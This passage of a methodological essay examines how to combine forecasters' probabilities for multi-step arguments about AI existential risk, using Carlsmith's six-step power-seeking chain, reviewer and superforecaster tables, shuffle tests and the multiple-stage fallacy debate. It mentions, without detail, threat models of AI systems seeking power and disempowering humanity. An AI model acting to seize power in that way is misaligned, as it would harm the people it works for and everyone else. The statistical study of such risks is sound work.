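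The calculation applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence, to the forecasters. The starting weights are the chances that Aida's or Bjorn's view is right. Both forecasters answer the question about step 2 supposing that step 1 has happened, which would be evidence for Bjorn, who expected it, over Aida, who thought it unlikely. An analyst who keeps the weights at 50:50 ignores that evidence, even though both forecasters were asked to take step 1 into account.

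Economists and philosophers have studied the same problem by asking whether pooling and updating commute, that is, give the same result in either order. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) shows that, for averages with fixed weights, the order makes no difference if the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of the event they then learn about. In a chain, this event is a step on which everyone gave the same answer, which multiplies every weight by the same number. Where they disagreed, their updated answers alone leave out the information in their earlier answers.

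Geometric pooling does commute with updating, as Sevilla claimed and Pettigrew (2017) also notes in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*. This advantage applies when the analyst pools a complete set of outcomes (the chain stops at step 1, the chain stops at step 2, and so on) and then conditions on one of them having been ruled out. Taking the geometric mean of odds one step at a time lacks this advantage. For Aida and Bjorn, it gives 77% for each step and 21% overall, whereas pooling their two totals gives 0.40%.

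A person's answer in one column can be a reason to give more or less weight to their answer in another, and this is lost when the columns are separated. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives an example. Mr X wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California, so he telephones two political scientists he has never met. He suspects that many professors are eccentric, so he also asks each for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and plans to ignore anyone who puts it above zero. Someone who receives only the answers about residence cannot apply that check.

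Reweighted step averages are easy to misread. They give the group's view of each step assuming the earlier steps came true, so the later averages mostly reflect the forecasters who gave the earlier steps high probabilities. Anyone who publishes them should also show the unweighted average for each step.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers answered

Carlsmith collected his reviewers' numbers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, last updated in October 2023. Open Philanthropy requested the reviews, and the reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and an anonymous software engineer. Ten people, counting Carlsmith, gave a definite percentage for each of the six steps in his argument: (1) the systems become possible, (2) there are incentives to build them, (3) aligned ones are much harder to build, (4) some cause great damage, (5) this disempowers humanity, and (6) the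 result is an existential catastrophe.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 43.5 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30.0 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11.4 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
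| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Column average | 62.2 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 84.9 | |
| Reweighted average | 62.2 | 65.8 | 58.8 | 66.0 | 70.8 | 94.0 | |

The average of the ten products is 10.6%. The column averages multiply to 5.6%, the arithmetic mean that mixing would approach. Mixing therefore removes almost half of the average risk these people assigned, much as it did in Bates's survey. The reweighted averages necessarily multiply to 10.6%.

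Step 5 contributes most to the gap, since its average rises from 52% to 71% when forecasters are weighted by their answers to the earlier steps. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland together hold 54% of the weight at that step, and both think disempowerment is likely. David Thorstad's 0.5% for step 5 lowers the plain average by nearly six points but barely affects the reweighted one, because he gave step 3 a probability of one in a thousand, a forecast that would have been badly wrong if step 3 had happened.

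The reviewers' stated reasons suggest why their answers are correlated. Kokotajlo thought that much of other people's optimism rested on warning shots, smaller accidents that would alert people in time, and he saw many ways for useful warnings never to arrive. That belief raises the answers to both steps 4 and 5. Thorstad's low answers seem to have had separate sources. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would tend to seek power at all, and he doubted that any loss of human control would be permanent. A correlation between columns can come from one belief that affects several answers or from several doubts held by the same sceptical person, and the numbers alone can't show which.

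No single reviewer creates the gap, though the two most worried ones create much of it.

| Rows used | Whole rows | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Without Thorstad | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Without Kokotajlo | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Without Kokotajlo and Lifland | 4.0% | 3.0% |

The geometric mean of odds barely changes with mixing, from 1.5% for whole rows to 1.4% for mixed answers, because nobody's product is close to 100%. But it depends heavily on Thorstad, and dropping his row raises the whole-row figure to about 5%.

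The calculation leaves out three rows. Nate Soares divided the argument into different steps. He gave 85% for step 1, 95% for something like step 3 without the step about incentives, and 95% for a catastrophe after that. David Wallace gave no number for step 6. A second anonymous reviewer skipped step 3, answered other steps with bounds such as "<<1%", and may have misread step 6. Their overall estimates were more than 77% for Soares, 2% for Wallace and below 0.001% for the anonymous reviewer. Adding these to the ten products raises the whole-row mean from 10.6% to about 14%. The 10.6% is a sound basis for comparing the two methods but a poor summary of what all thirteen people believed. It also uses Kokotajlo's product of 43.5%, although he put the overall risk at 65%.

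This is not quite the table that Bates used in 2022. Carlsmith added Ben Levinstein's answers in July 2023.

### A shuffle test

The gap between 10.6% and 5.6% is a fact about these ten rows. It would still arise by luck sometimes, even if people's answers to the six steps had nothing to do with one another. Anyone can check how often with a spreadsheet or a few lines of code:

1. Multiply out each complete row and take the arithmetic mean of the products.
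2. Shuffle each column separately, so that every number stays in its column but lands on a random row, and take the mean of the row products again.
3. Repeat the shuffling 10,000 times and count how often a shuffled table matches or beats the real one.

Shuffling, unlike mixing, uses each answer exactly once, so every shuffled table has the same column averages as the original. The average result over all possible shuffles equals the product of the column averages, here 5.6%. The spread of the results can also be calculated exactly from the average and the average square of each column. For the ten reviewers, the standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points. The real figure is four standard deviations above the average, and roughly one shuffle in a thousand, or fewer, should come out that high.

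A second group gives a much weaker result. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, put Carlsmith's questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Twenty of them answered every step. Their products average 1.5% and their column averages multiply to 0.9%, again a large proportional gap. But the shuffled results have a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, so the 1.5% is only 1.3 standard deviations above the middle of those results, and roughly one shuffle in ten would give a higher figure.

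One forecaster, who was not an AI expert, accounts for nearly all of the gap. This person gave 85%, 95%, 100%, 100%, 20% and 99%, which multiply to 16%. Without that row, the whole-row mean is 0.71% and the mixed figure is 0.70%. The correlation between steps 3 and 5 is 0.91 among the ten reviewers and 0.17 among the superforecasters, so a gap measured in one group is a poor guide to the gap in another. The difference in correlation is plausible because the reviewers included some well-known pessimists and sceptics with developed views of the whole argument, while the superforecasters mostly agreed that the later steps were unlikely.

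A high count in the third step of the test does not prove that the answers are unrelated, either. The superforecasters' whole-row mean is 66% above the mixed one, which matters to anyone using the number, but with twenty people the test cannot show whether a gap of that size comes from a real link between the answers or from luck. The whole-row mean is still the average of what those people's answers implied. The test is best used to judge whether a gap would probably appear again with different respondents.

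No covariance formula connects the median of the products with the product of the medians, and multiplying medians can err in either direction. When the superforecasters first answered, alone, the column medians multiplied to 0.9%, three times the median of their overall figures, 0.3%. They then discussed the questions as a team and revised their answers, joined by other superforecasters. In the final round, in May 2023, the medians multiplied to about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall median of 1%.

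### Low answers from the same few people

The 2022 survey's full answer table is not public, but Bates published a count that helps. A commenter had noticed that two of the three lowest numbers in the reviewers' table came from one person, and argued that mixing gave such optimists too much weight. In reply, Bates counted how many respondents to the 2022 survey had given several answers under 10%.

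| Answers under 10% | People in the survey | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 26.2 |
| One | 5 | 12.8 |
| Two | 2 | 2.6 |
| Three or more | 3 | 0.3 |

Of the last three people, two gave three low answers and one gave four. The chance column assumes that the 19 low answers fell at random among the table's 252 cells, so each cell had a 7.5% chance of holding one. Under that assumption, three or more people would give at least three low answers in about one survey in 270.

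Low answers were probably more common at some steps than at others, but this would only strengthen the result. If all 19 had fallen at three steps, with equal chances at each, the expected number of people with three or more low answers would be about 0.14 instead of 0.3.

Bates accepted that the count showed some "optimism bias", but thought it too weak to overturn the conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely than high-risk ones. That conclusion may hold, but the count bears directly on how many low-risk worlds the simulation produced. Ten of the 42 people, fewer than one in four, gave any answer under 10%. Under mixing, about three composite worlds in eight contain at least one such answer, because each world draws its six answers separately. When one respondent gave several low answers, most of them had little effect in absolute terms, because the product was already near zero.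 Mixing spreads those extra low answers into combinations with the answers of people who gave none.

The effect on the arithmetic mean works in the same way. A pessimist's row of high answers has a high product only if no low answer enters it, and mixing puts low answers into most such rows. When the low answers stay clustered in the optimists' rows, they don't reduce the other forecasters' products, which is why the whole-row mean in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* was so far above the mixed one.

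### Small samples, blank answers and logarithms

With few respondents, tests of single correlations can miss almost all the real ones. With ten people, a correlation must be about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with twenty, about 0.44. Testing the mean of the row products partly avoids this problem, because it combines the effects of all the links between columns, including those among three or more.

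Even so, a small sample leaves the level of risk uncertain. The standard error of the reviewers' 10.6%, a measure of how much it would vary between similar groups of ten, is about 4.6 points, nearly as large as the gap that mixing created. The shuffle test keeps the same numbers in each column, so it can give strong evidence that these ten people's answers are related even when the average opinion of a wider group is poorly known.

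Blank answers affect the two methods differently. Mixing can use an incomplete row, since it draws from whatever each column holds. Adding Wallace's five answers to the reviewers' columns moves the mixed figure only from 5.6% to 5.5%. To combine whole rows, an analyst has to drop him, guess his missing answer or use the total he wrote down. A spreadsheet function that multiplies a range of cells usually skips the empty ones, which amounts to filling each blank with 100% and raises that person's product. Bates did not explain how the products behind the 17.3% treated blanks, so skipped cells may have inflated that figure. The safest comparison uses the same complete rows for both methods and separately reports what the dropped people believed. The separate report matters for people like Soares, whose answers were missing because he disagreed with how Carlsmith had divided the argument, and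 who was also the most pessimistic of the thirteen.

The scale on which an analyst measures correlation should match the result being studied. The commenter who told Bates to correlate the logarithms of the answers was right about the shape of the distribution. The variance of the log of a product is the sum of the variances of the logs plus twice the sum of their covariances, so correlations between the logs affect how widely the products spread on a log scale, and therefore the share of worlds below a threshold such as 3%. For the arithmetic mean, though, the covariance formula uses the raw probabilities, so Bates's original table was on the right scale.

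Raw probabilities and logs can give different results for the same people. Suppose Thorstad had answered 0.0001% to step 3 instead of 0.1%. The reviewers' arithmetic mean and the raw correlations would not visibly change, because both answers are about 51 points below the column average. On the log scale, his answer would be three factors of ten further from the others, and the geometric mean of odds for the ten rows would halve. The correlation between steps 3 and 5 is 0.98 on logs, largely because of Thorstad's answers. Without him it falls to 0.75, while the raw correlation falls only from 0.91 to 0.87. An analyst who uses logs should therefore rerun the test without the most extreme respondent.

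## Choosing the steps, and the case against long chains

The shuffle test takes the steps as given, but whoever wrote the questions chose how many steps there are and whether disaster requires all of them. These choices can change the result by more than mixing different people's answers does. Some critics argue that long chains give estimates that are too low even when one person answers every step.

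### The multiple-stage fallacy

In early 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave this complaint a name, the "multiple-stage fallacy", in a Facebook post. Someone commits the fallacy by listing the stages an event must pass through, giving each a probability, multiplying them and trusting the small number that results. He attributed the fallacy to three errors.

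When people estimate the later steps of a chain, they condition too weakly on the earlier ones and picture the world they expect now. Yudkowsky thought this happens even when people try to condition, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one. People also treat a step as necessary when the outcome could come about without it, and they avoid extreme answers. Someone who never goes above 80% will end at 26% at most after six steps and 11% after ten, even for an event that is certain. Yudkowsky added that a sceptic who wants a low number will be tempted to add more steps.

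His main example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the news site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a site that explained technical ideas, lists Silver's six stages: free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation, and endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and six halves multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%, while a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages implied 25%.

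Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so Trump's nomination alone is weak evidence against the method. The market price is better evidence, because it bears on the claim that the last two stages would still be even bets after Trump had passed the first four. Silver's later numbers also count against the method. In early January 2016 he was giving Trump a 12% or 13% chance (Morris 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). No state had voted yet, so Trump had passed at most two stages. Four more at 50% would have given him 6%, about half of Silver's estimate.

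Others explained the miss differently. Morris reports that Silver himself blamed the lack of a formal model. Silver's team had turned "subjective odds" into percentages because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and offers little data. Sam Wang (2016), a Princeton election forecaster, suspected in *Did data journalism lose* that writers who found Trump disagreeable had engaged in motivated reasoning. Neither account contradicts Yudkowsky's, but together they make the example less clear-cut, because the same people might have given an equally low figure if asked in 2015 for a single overall estimate.

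An invented example shows how large the conditioning error could be. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that Trump's support is solid, giving him a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that it is soft, giving him a 45% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45, or 50%, the same as Silver's. But every stage that Trump passes makes solid support more likely, so the forecaster's answers should rise from 50% at the first stage to 55%, 62%, 71%, 79% and 86% at the later ones. They multiply to 8%, five times Silver's figure. After four stages, the chance of passing the remaining two is 68%, not far from the market price.

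This is the same calculation as the reweighted averages for Aida and Bjorn, with two pictures of Trump's support in place of two forecasters. Someone who writes 50% six times has lost the link between the stages, much as mixing forecasters' numbers loses the link between one person's answers. An analyst who keeps each forecaster's answers together can still inherit this error, because it is already in those answers.

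Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that all his probabilities were conditional, that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none with more than a tiny chance, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that people find it hard to take in several imagined surprises at once, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that together they came to 75%, which he later fixed.

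Kaufman's wider defence was that businesses multiply steps all the time. A company estimates how many visitors will open a page, fill in a form and pay, and the product predicts sales better than a guess at the total. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the company has usually counted the people who reached each step, so its figure for the last step comes only from visitors who completed the earlier ones. In a chain about an event that has never happened, each forecaster has to imagine that the earlier steps have occurred. Kaufman was right, though, that two examples are too few to show how often the method fails, and he asked readers for more.

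### Soares, Carlsmith and the case for many ways to fail

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares made the same charge against Carlsmith's chain in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. His overall estimate of the risk was the highest among Carlsmith's reviewers. Soares argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain, their answers will hover around 50%, and a chain of n steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, and Soares suspected that the number of steps had produced it.

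Soares tested the effect on himself. His answers to a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. His quick answers to the six-step version were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, or 69%. Splitting the argument further lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was on guard against the problem, and he thought his real probability was higher than either figure.

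Carlsmith's numbers fit the theory less well. His six answers ranged from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of about 61%. His three-step version came to about 5%, as the six-step version had, although a habit of answering near 50% should have pushed it towards 12.5%. This is weak evidence against the simplest form of the charge, because Carlsmith knew his six-step result when he filled in the shorter version and could have matched it without meaning to.

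Carlsmith replied that arguments differ in how many things they really require. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them has separate steps, and the forecaster should multiply their probabilities. The skill is to cut an argument "at the joints", so that it has one step for each separate uncertainty. Where one hidden factor drives several steps, Carlsmith wanted to make it a step of its own. For Trump, this might be whether he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he suggested very fast progress, general incompetence in society's response, or Yudkowsky being right about most things.

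Soares thought few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and Carlsmith said he had been considering a higher answer to step 5 for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 60% would move his total from 5.1% to 7.7%. But he did not accept that the six steps missed most of the danger, since nearly every story of an AI takeover includes them. He also thought AI's arrival, the difficulty of aligning it, and humanity's failure to cope were separate enough that three steps was close to the minimum.

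Soares's other objection was to the shape of the argument. Carlsmith had also written a version in which humanity survives if any one of several things goes well, to check whether people answer differently when the question is framed hopefully. Soares pointed out that this version has the same problem, since answering 50% to each of six chances to survive makes survival 63 in 64 likely. He wanted to see a chain in which survival needs everything to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Answers of 50%, 75% and 60% make survival only 22.5% likely.

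Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. If humanity always survives when all three hold, and half the time otherwise, its chance of survival is 22.5% plus half of 77.5%, or 61%. If it survives only one time in five without all three, the chance is 38%. So the survival chain depends on a number it leaves out, the chance of surviving when not all three hold, just as Carlsmith's chain depends on how much risk lies outside his six steps.

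Soares later made a longer list of things that must go right, and anticipated the charge that he was now committing the fallacy in reverse. He agreed that the items are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the next. He wrote that adding items could not push the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. Silver's estimate, which multiplied six probabilities of one half, had no such floor.

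A low total can also come from confident answers to individual steps. David Thorstad's total was tiny mostly because he gave 0.1% to step 3 and 0.5% to step 5. If he had written 50% for both, his total would have been 1.1%, about 50,000 times higher. The habit of staying near the middle cannot explain his result, so disputing it means disputing those two numbers.

### The superforecasters' answers

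Good Judgment surveyed its superforecasters about Carlsmith's report, in a project that the Future Fund began and Open Philanthropy paid for after FTX collapsed. It described the "multi-stage fallacy" to them and asked each person whether multiplying their answers gave a figure significantly higher or lower than the one they would have given for the whole argument. The table shows the medians after the forecasters had discussed the questions and revised their answers.

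| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The systems become possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Aligned ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall figure | 5% | 1% |

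The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps and much lower ones for the last three. Their stated overall risk of 1% is five times the product of their step answers, which is what would happen if they didn't fully condition each step on the earlier ones. Raising the product to 1% by changing only step 5 would mean increasing that answer from 5% to 24%.

But the product of the step medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. The gap also ran in the opposite direction in the first round, before the forecasters conferred, which it should not have done if long chains always pulled people's numbers down. So the project provides little evidence of a steady downward bias. A better test would compare the product of each person's step estimates with that person's overall estimate.

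Carlsmith thought step 6 was largely an ethical question about how bad it would be for AI systems to hold power permanently, so he saw less reason to defer to skilled forecasters on it. Using his 95% instead of the superforecasters' 40% raises their product to about 0.5%, so this one judgement accounts for much of the gap between 0.2% and 1%.

On a shorter set of questions, the superforecasters' medians were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, more than ten times the product of the six medians. Part of the difference must come from the extra 130 years and from the looser wording, which doesn't require the disaster to follow Carlsmith's steps. The project changed the dates and the number of steps together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

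### Ten steps and five

The longest chain in this debate concerns AI's arrival, not its dangers. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They and Bates, whose averaging Sanders criticised, entered the same Open Philanthropy contest. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

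| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for such AI | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Vastly more chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% |
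| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |
| Product | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argued that theirs avoided two of the errors Yudkowsky describes. Conditioning on earlier steps had raised some of their estimates and lowered others. Given AGI, they expected people to build chip factories far faster than today, but they also expected higher risks of war and regulation. To allow for alternative routes, they had worded the steps broadly enough to cover many kinds of technology.

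One critic replied that the steps can compensate for one another. Better algorithms need less computing power, and cheaper chips can make up for inefficient algorithms. If five independent quantities have symmetrical distributions, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2. If success depends on something like the total, a chain that requires every part to succeed will give far too low a probability. Sanders answered that their probabilities were conditional and so already accounted for progress in one area speeding up the others. Conditioning helps, but it cannot correct for including a step that isn't necessary.

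Another critic objected to the order of the steps. The first five steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the five derailments cut this to 0.4%. But if the technology is already in place by 2043, no derailment has prevented it, so the chance of avoiding one should be close to 100%. The two authors can answer this objection by reading their first five answers as estimates that assume no derailment, and a footnote in their essay allows for a different order. Their answers on war and regulation, however, assume AGI is coming. The choice of reading can move the total from 0.4% to 1.1%, and the title's claim holds only at the lower figure.

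Much the same argument came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog included a five-step estimate in his review. He gave a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, then 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods fail too, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they can then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%. He denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, since each answer assumed the earlier failures.

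Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, thought the blogger had made all three errors anyway. The blogger had defended his numbers partly by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning a general sense of how often such claims prove true. Harms replied that this makes no sense for a step that assumes a long series of failures has already happened. Someone who gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds cautious, would end up with a 63% chance of extinction over the century. The example also shows that a chain can inflate a risk when its steps lead towards safety.

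How much the blogger's estimate changes depends mostly on how far the failure of one safeguard would lower his confidence in the next. If the failure of ordinary training lowered his confidence in better methods from 70% to 50%, and the failure of those methods lowered his confidence in a shutdown from 60% to 40%, his total would rise from 2.6% to 6.5%. The routes to catastrophe that his chain omits matter more, since he separately gave an 8% chance to a catastrophe in which people misuse an AI that obeys them, about three times the risk from his whole chain.

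### When there are several routes to disaster

Once an analyst adds alternative routes, mixing can raise the result instead of lowering it. Suppose any one of four independent events would cause a disaster. One forecaster gives each event a 1% chance, and the other gives each 50%. The first forecaster's overall risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%, and the second's is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The average of the two is 49%. Mixing their answers gives an average 74.5% chance of avoiding each event, so the average risk is 1 − 0.745⁴, or 69%.

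The algebra is the same as before, applied to safety. With several routes, safety requires avoiding all of them, so mixing makes safety look less likely, and the risk higher, than the forecasters' own answers imply. For two routes, the average of the whole-row risks equals the mixed figure minus the covariance, whereas for a two-step chain it equals the mixed figure plus the covariance.

Many real models combine both shapes, and then the direction can depend on a detail. Suppose each route to disaster has two steps, and the forecasters are the two from the start of the report, one who answers 90% to everything and one who answers 10%.

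| Independent routes, two steps each | Whole rows | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 25% |
| 2 | 49% | 44% |
| 3 | 51% | 58% |
| 4 | 52% | 68% |

Mixing the two forecasters' answers makes the estimated risk too low with one or two routes and too high with three or more, even though neither forecaster has changed an answer. A high answer raises the risk more when the other answer in the same route is also high, but less when another route is already likely.

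This affects how Bates's result bears on the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares. Mixing lowered the average risk in Bates's chain of steps towards catastrophe, but it would lower the chance of survival if applied to Soares's three requirements for it. If one of the same two forecasters answered 90% to all three and the other answered 10%, the average chance of survival would be 36.5% with each forecaster's answers kept together and 12.5% with mixing. An analyst who mixed answers to both arguments would find both catastrophe and survival unlikely.

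### Testing a choice of steps

Turning a hidden factor into a question is the most useful repair in this debate, because it shortens the chain and keeps the link that people find hard to imagine. In the Trump example, a forecaster could estimate the chance that his support was solid, then the chance of nomination in each case. With the numbers above, this gives 10% × 74% + 90% × 0.8%, or about 8%, and the forecaster doesn't have to update five times in a row. The method works only if the forecaster can name the factor in advance. Carlsmith's candidates for AI, such as Yudkowsky being right about most things, show how hard it can be to word a factor so that everyone interprets it the same way.

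An analyst can test whether the length of a chain affects the answers by asking half the group about a step as one question and the other half about the same step as two. If the first half answers 60%, the second half's two answers should multiply to about 60%, as 75% and 80% do. If the second half answers 60% to each part, the product is 36%, and splitting the step has lowered the estimate. Using separate groups is better than asking everyone both ways, because people who remember their first answer can adjust the second to match. With a few dozen respondents, only a large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between the two halves.

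The same test works for routes. Kaufman's example was a person who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. Unless this person is sure that a war with either country would mean a war with both, the last two answers imply that war is more than 50% likely. Listing more routes can raise a risk estimate, just as listing more steps can lower it.

Asking forecasters directly for the overall probability is an easy way to check the product of the steps, but it does little to show which figure is right. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives several reasons why forecasts of extinction from AI may be too high, including that worried people are more likely to enter the field and that scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. In one of its thought experiments, a perfect forecaster is compared with another who is identical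 except for never going below 1%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second is worse. Reluctance to give extreme answers, which makes the product of a long chain too low, can therefore make a direct answer about a very rare event too high. When the two figures differ, forecasters should review both and say which they would change.

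Different structures can also give different results from the same survey, as Bates showed in a second essay for the 2023 contest. Bates agreed with Soares that Carlsmith's layout treats catastrophe as a narrow target, but wished Soares had offered an alternative with probabilities that others could run. Bates then turned the chain into a race, in which an AI catastrophe happens only if nobody solves alignment first and no other disaster comes earlier. Bates fixed the chance of each step at its average, instead of drawing it from different people, so that any change would come from the structure. The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

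The race lowers the risk because it adds ways for the catastrophe not to happen. A model that included misuse, or several kinds of AI failure, would add ways for it to happen and could raise the risk by as much or more. Bates's demand that critics publish a model they can put numbers into is fair, and it applies equally to people who publish a single chain. An analyst who has answers to one set of steps could at least write a second set in which survival requires every step to go right, ask a different group to answer it, and report both totals.

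## Asking forecasters so that the links between their answers are recorded

Keeping people's answers together, running the shuffle test and reweighting the step averages all require a table in which each row holds one person's answers to every step. Nobody can rebuild that table from published averages, so the analyst has to plan for it while writing the survey.

Even if every forecaster answers every step and the questions are worded conditionally, the answers can't show whether a forecaster is unsure about several steps for the same reason, so the analyst needs to ask about that separately.

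### Writing the survey

A common way to shorten a long survey is to send different questions to different people. For a chain, this fills every column but produces no complete rows. If nobody has time for all six steps, the analyst can give each person two or more, arranged so that each of the 15 possible pairs has some people answering both steps. These answers are enough to estimate the covariance of each pair, but not the terms for larger groups of columns. If the panel answers in several rounds, each person needs the same code in every round.

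Experts may not want their names attached to their answers. *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks* (Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues, 2025) lists its seven experts by name but reports their results under the letters A to G, in an order unrelated to the list. This keeps each expert's answers together. In a small panel, a distinctive set of answers can still identify the expert, so the analyst should ask permission to publish each expert's full set before anyone answers.

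The standard instruction for conditional questions is easy to misread. One mistake, which psychologists call confusion of the inverse, is to give the chance of A given B when the question asks for B given A. In Carlsmith's chain, step 4 is a trillion dollars of damage and step 5 is the disempowerment of humanity. Someone who writes 95% for step 5 because disempowerment would surely involve that much damage has given the chance of step 4 given step 5, not the chance of step 5 given step 4.

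Another mistake is to answer a step with the chance that it and all the earlier steps happen. Carlsmith's answer to step 5 was 40%, and the product of his first five answers was 5.4%. If he had entered 5.4% for step 5, he would have counted the first four steps twice, and his total would have been 0.7% instead of 5.1%.

Writing out the whole condition at every step helps, and so may asking for a count: "Imagine 100 cases in which steps 1 to 4 have all come true. In how many does step 5 follow?" *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways to ask experts about linked quantities, but its evidence that counts improve accuracy comes from questions about single quantities. The review also describes an experiment by Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) in which participants gave contradictory conditional probabilities until the researchers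 gave them a table of the joint probabilities, which improved their answers greatly. A survey about a chain could similarly show each respondent the running product after every step. Some people will then adjust their answers towards a total they like, so the analyst should save both the original and the adjusted answers.

**Ranges.** One fault of the 2022 survey was that it asked for single numbers, which can't show how unsure a person is. But asking for a separate range for each step can still lose the links between steps. Suppose Dana thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. She would put steps 3 and 5 both at 70% if it is hard, and both at 10% if it is easy, so she writes 40% for each step, with a range from 10% to 70%. Multiplying her best guesses gives 16%, and multiplying random draws taken separately from each range gives the same result on average. But her view implies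 25%, the average of 49% (70% × 70%) and 1% (10% × 10%).

If Dana had conditioned fully, she would have answered 62.5% to step 5, because step 3 coming true would be strong evidence that alignment is hard. A follow-up question can reveal this mistake: "Suppose you learned that the top of your range for step 3 was right. What would you now say for step 5?" An answer of 70% instead of 40% shows that both ranges depend on the same uncertainty.

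Respondents should estimate the overall probability before they see the steps, and again after answering them, when the screen shows the product of their answers. The product can't influence the first estimate, but that estimate has its own bias. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that people with more experience of the separate events became better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but still overestimated the chance of several events happening together. So even people whose step answers are sound can be expected to give a direct estimate above the product.

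A forecaster who answers 0% for step 3 has a good reason to leave the later steps blank. The probability of step 4 given step 3 is the probability of both divided by the probability of step 3, so it is undefined when step 3 has a probability of zero. The survey should respond to a 0% by asking "one in how many?", and then ask the forecaster to suppose they were wrong and continue. If the answer is 100%, the survey should ask the same question about the chance that the step fails. If the analyst still has to replace some answers to calculate an average, as Bates did, the published table should keep the originals.

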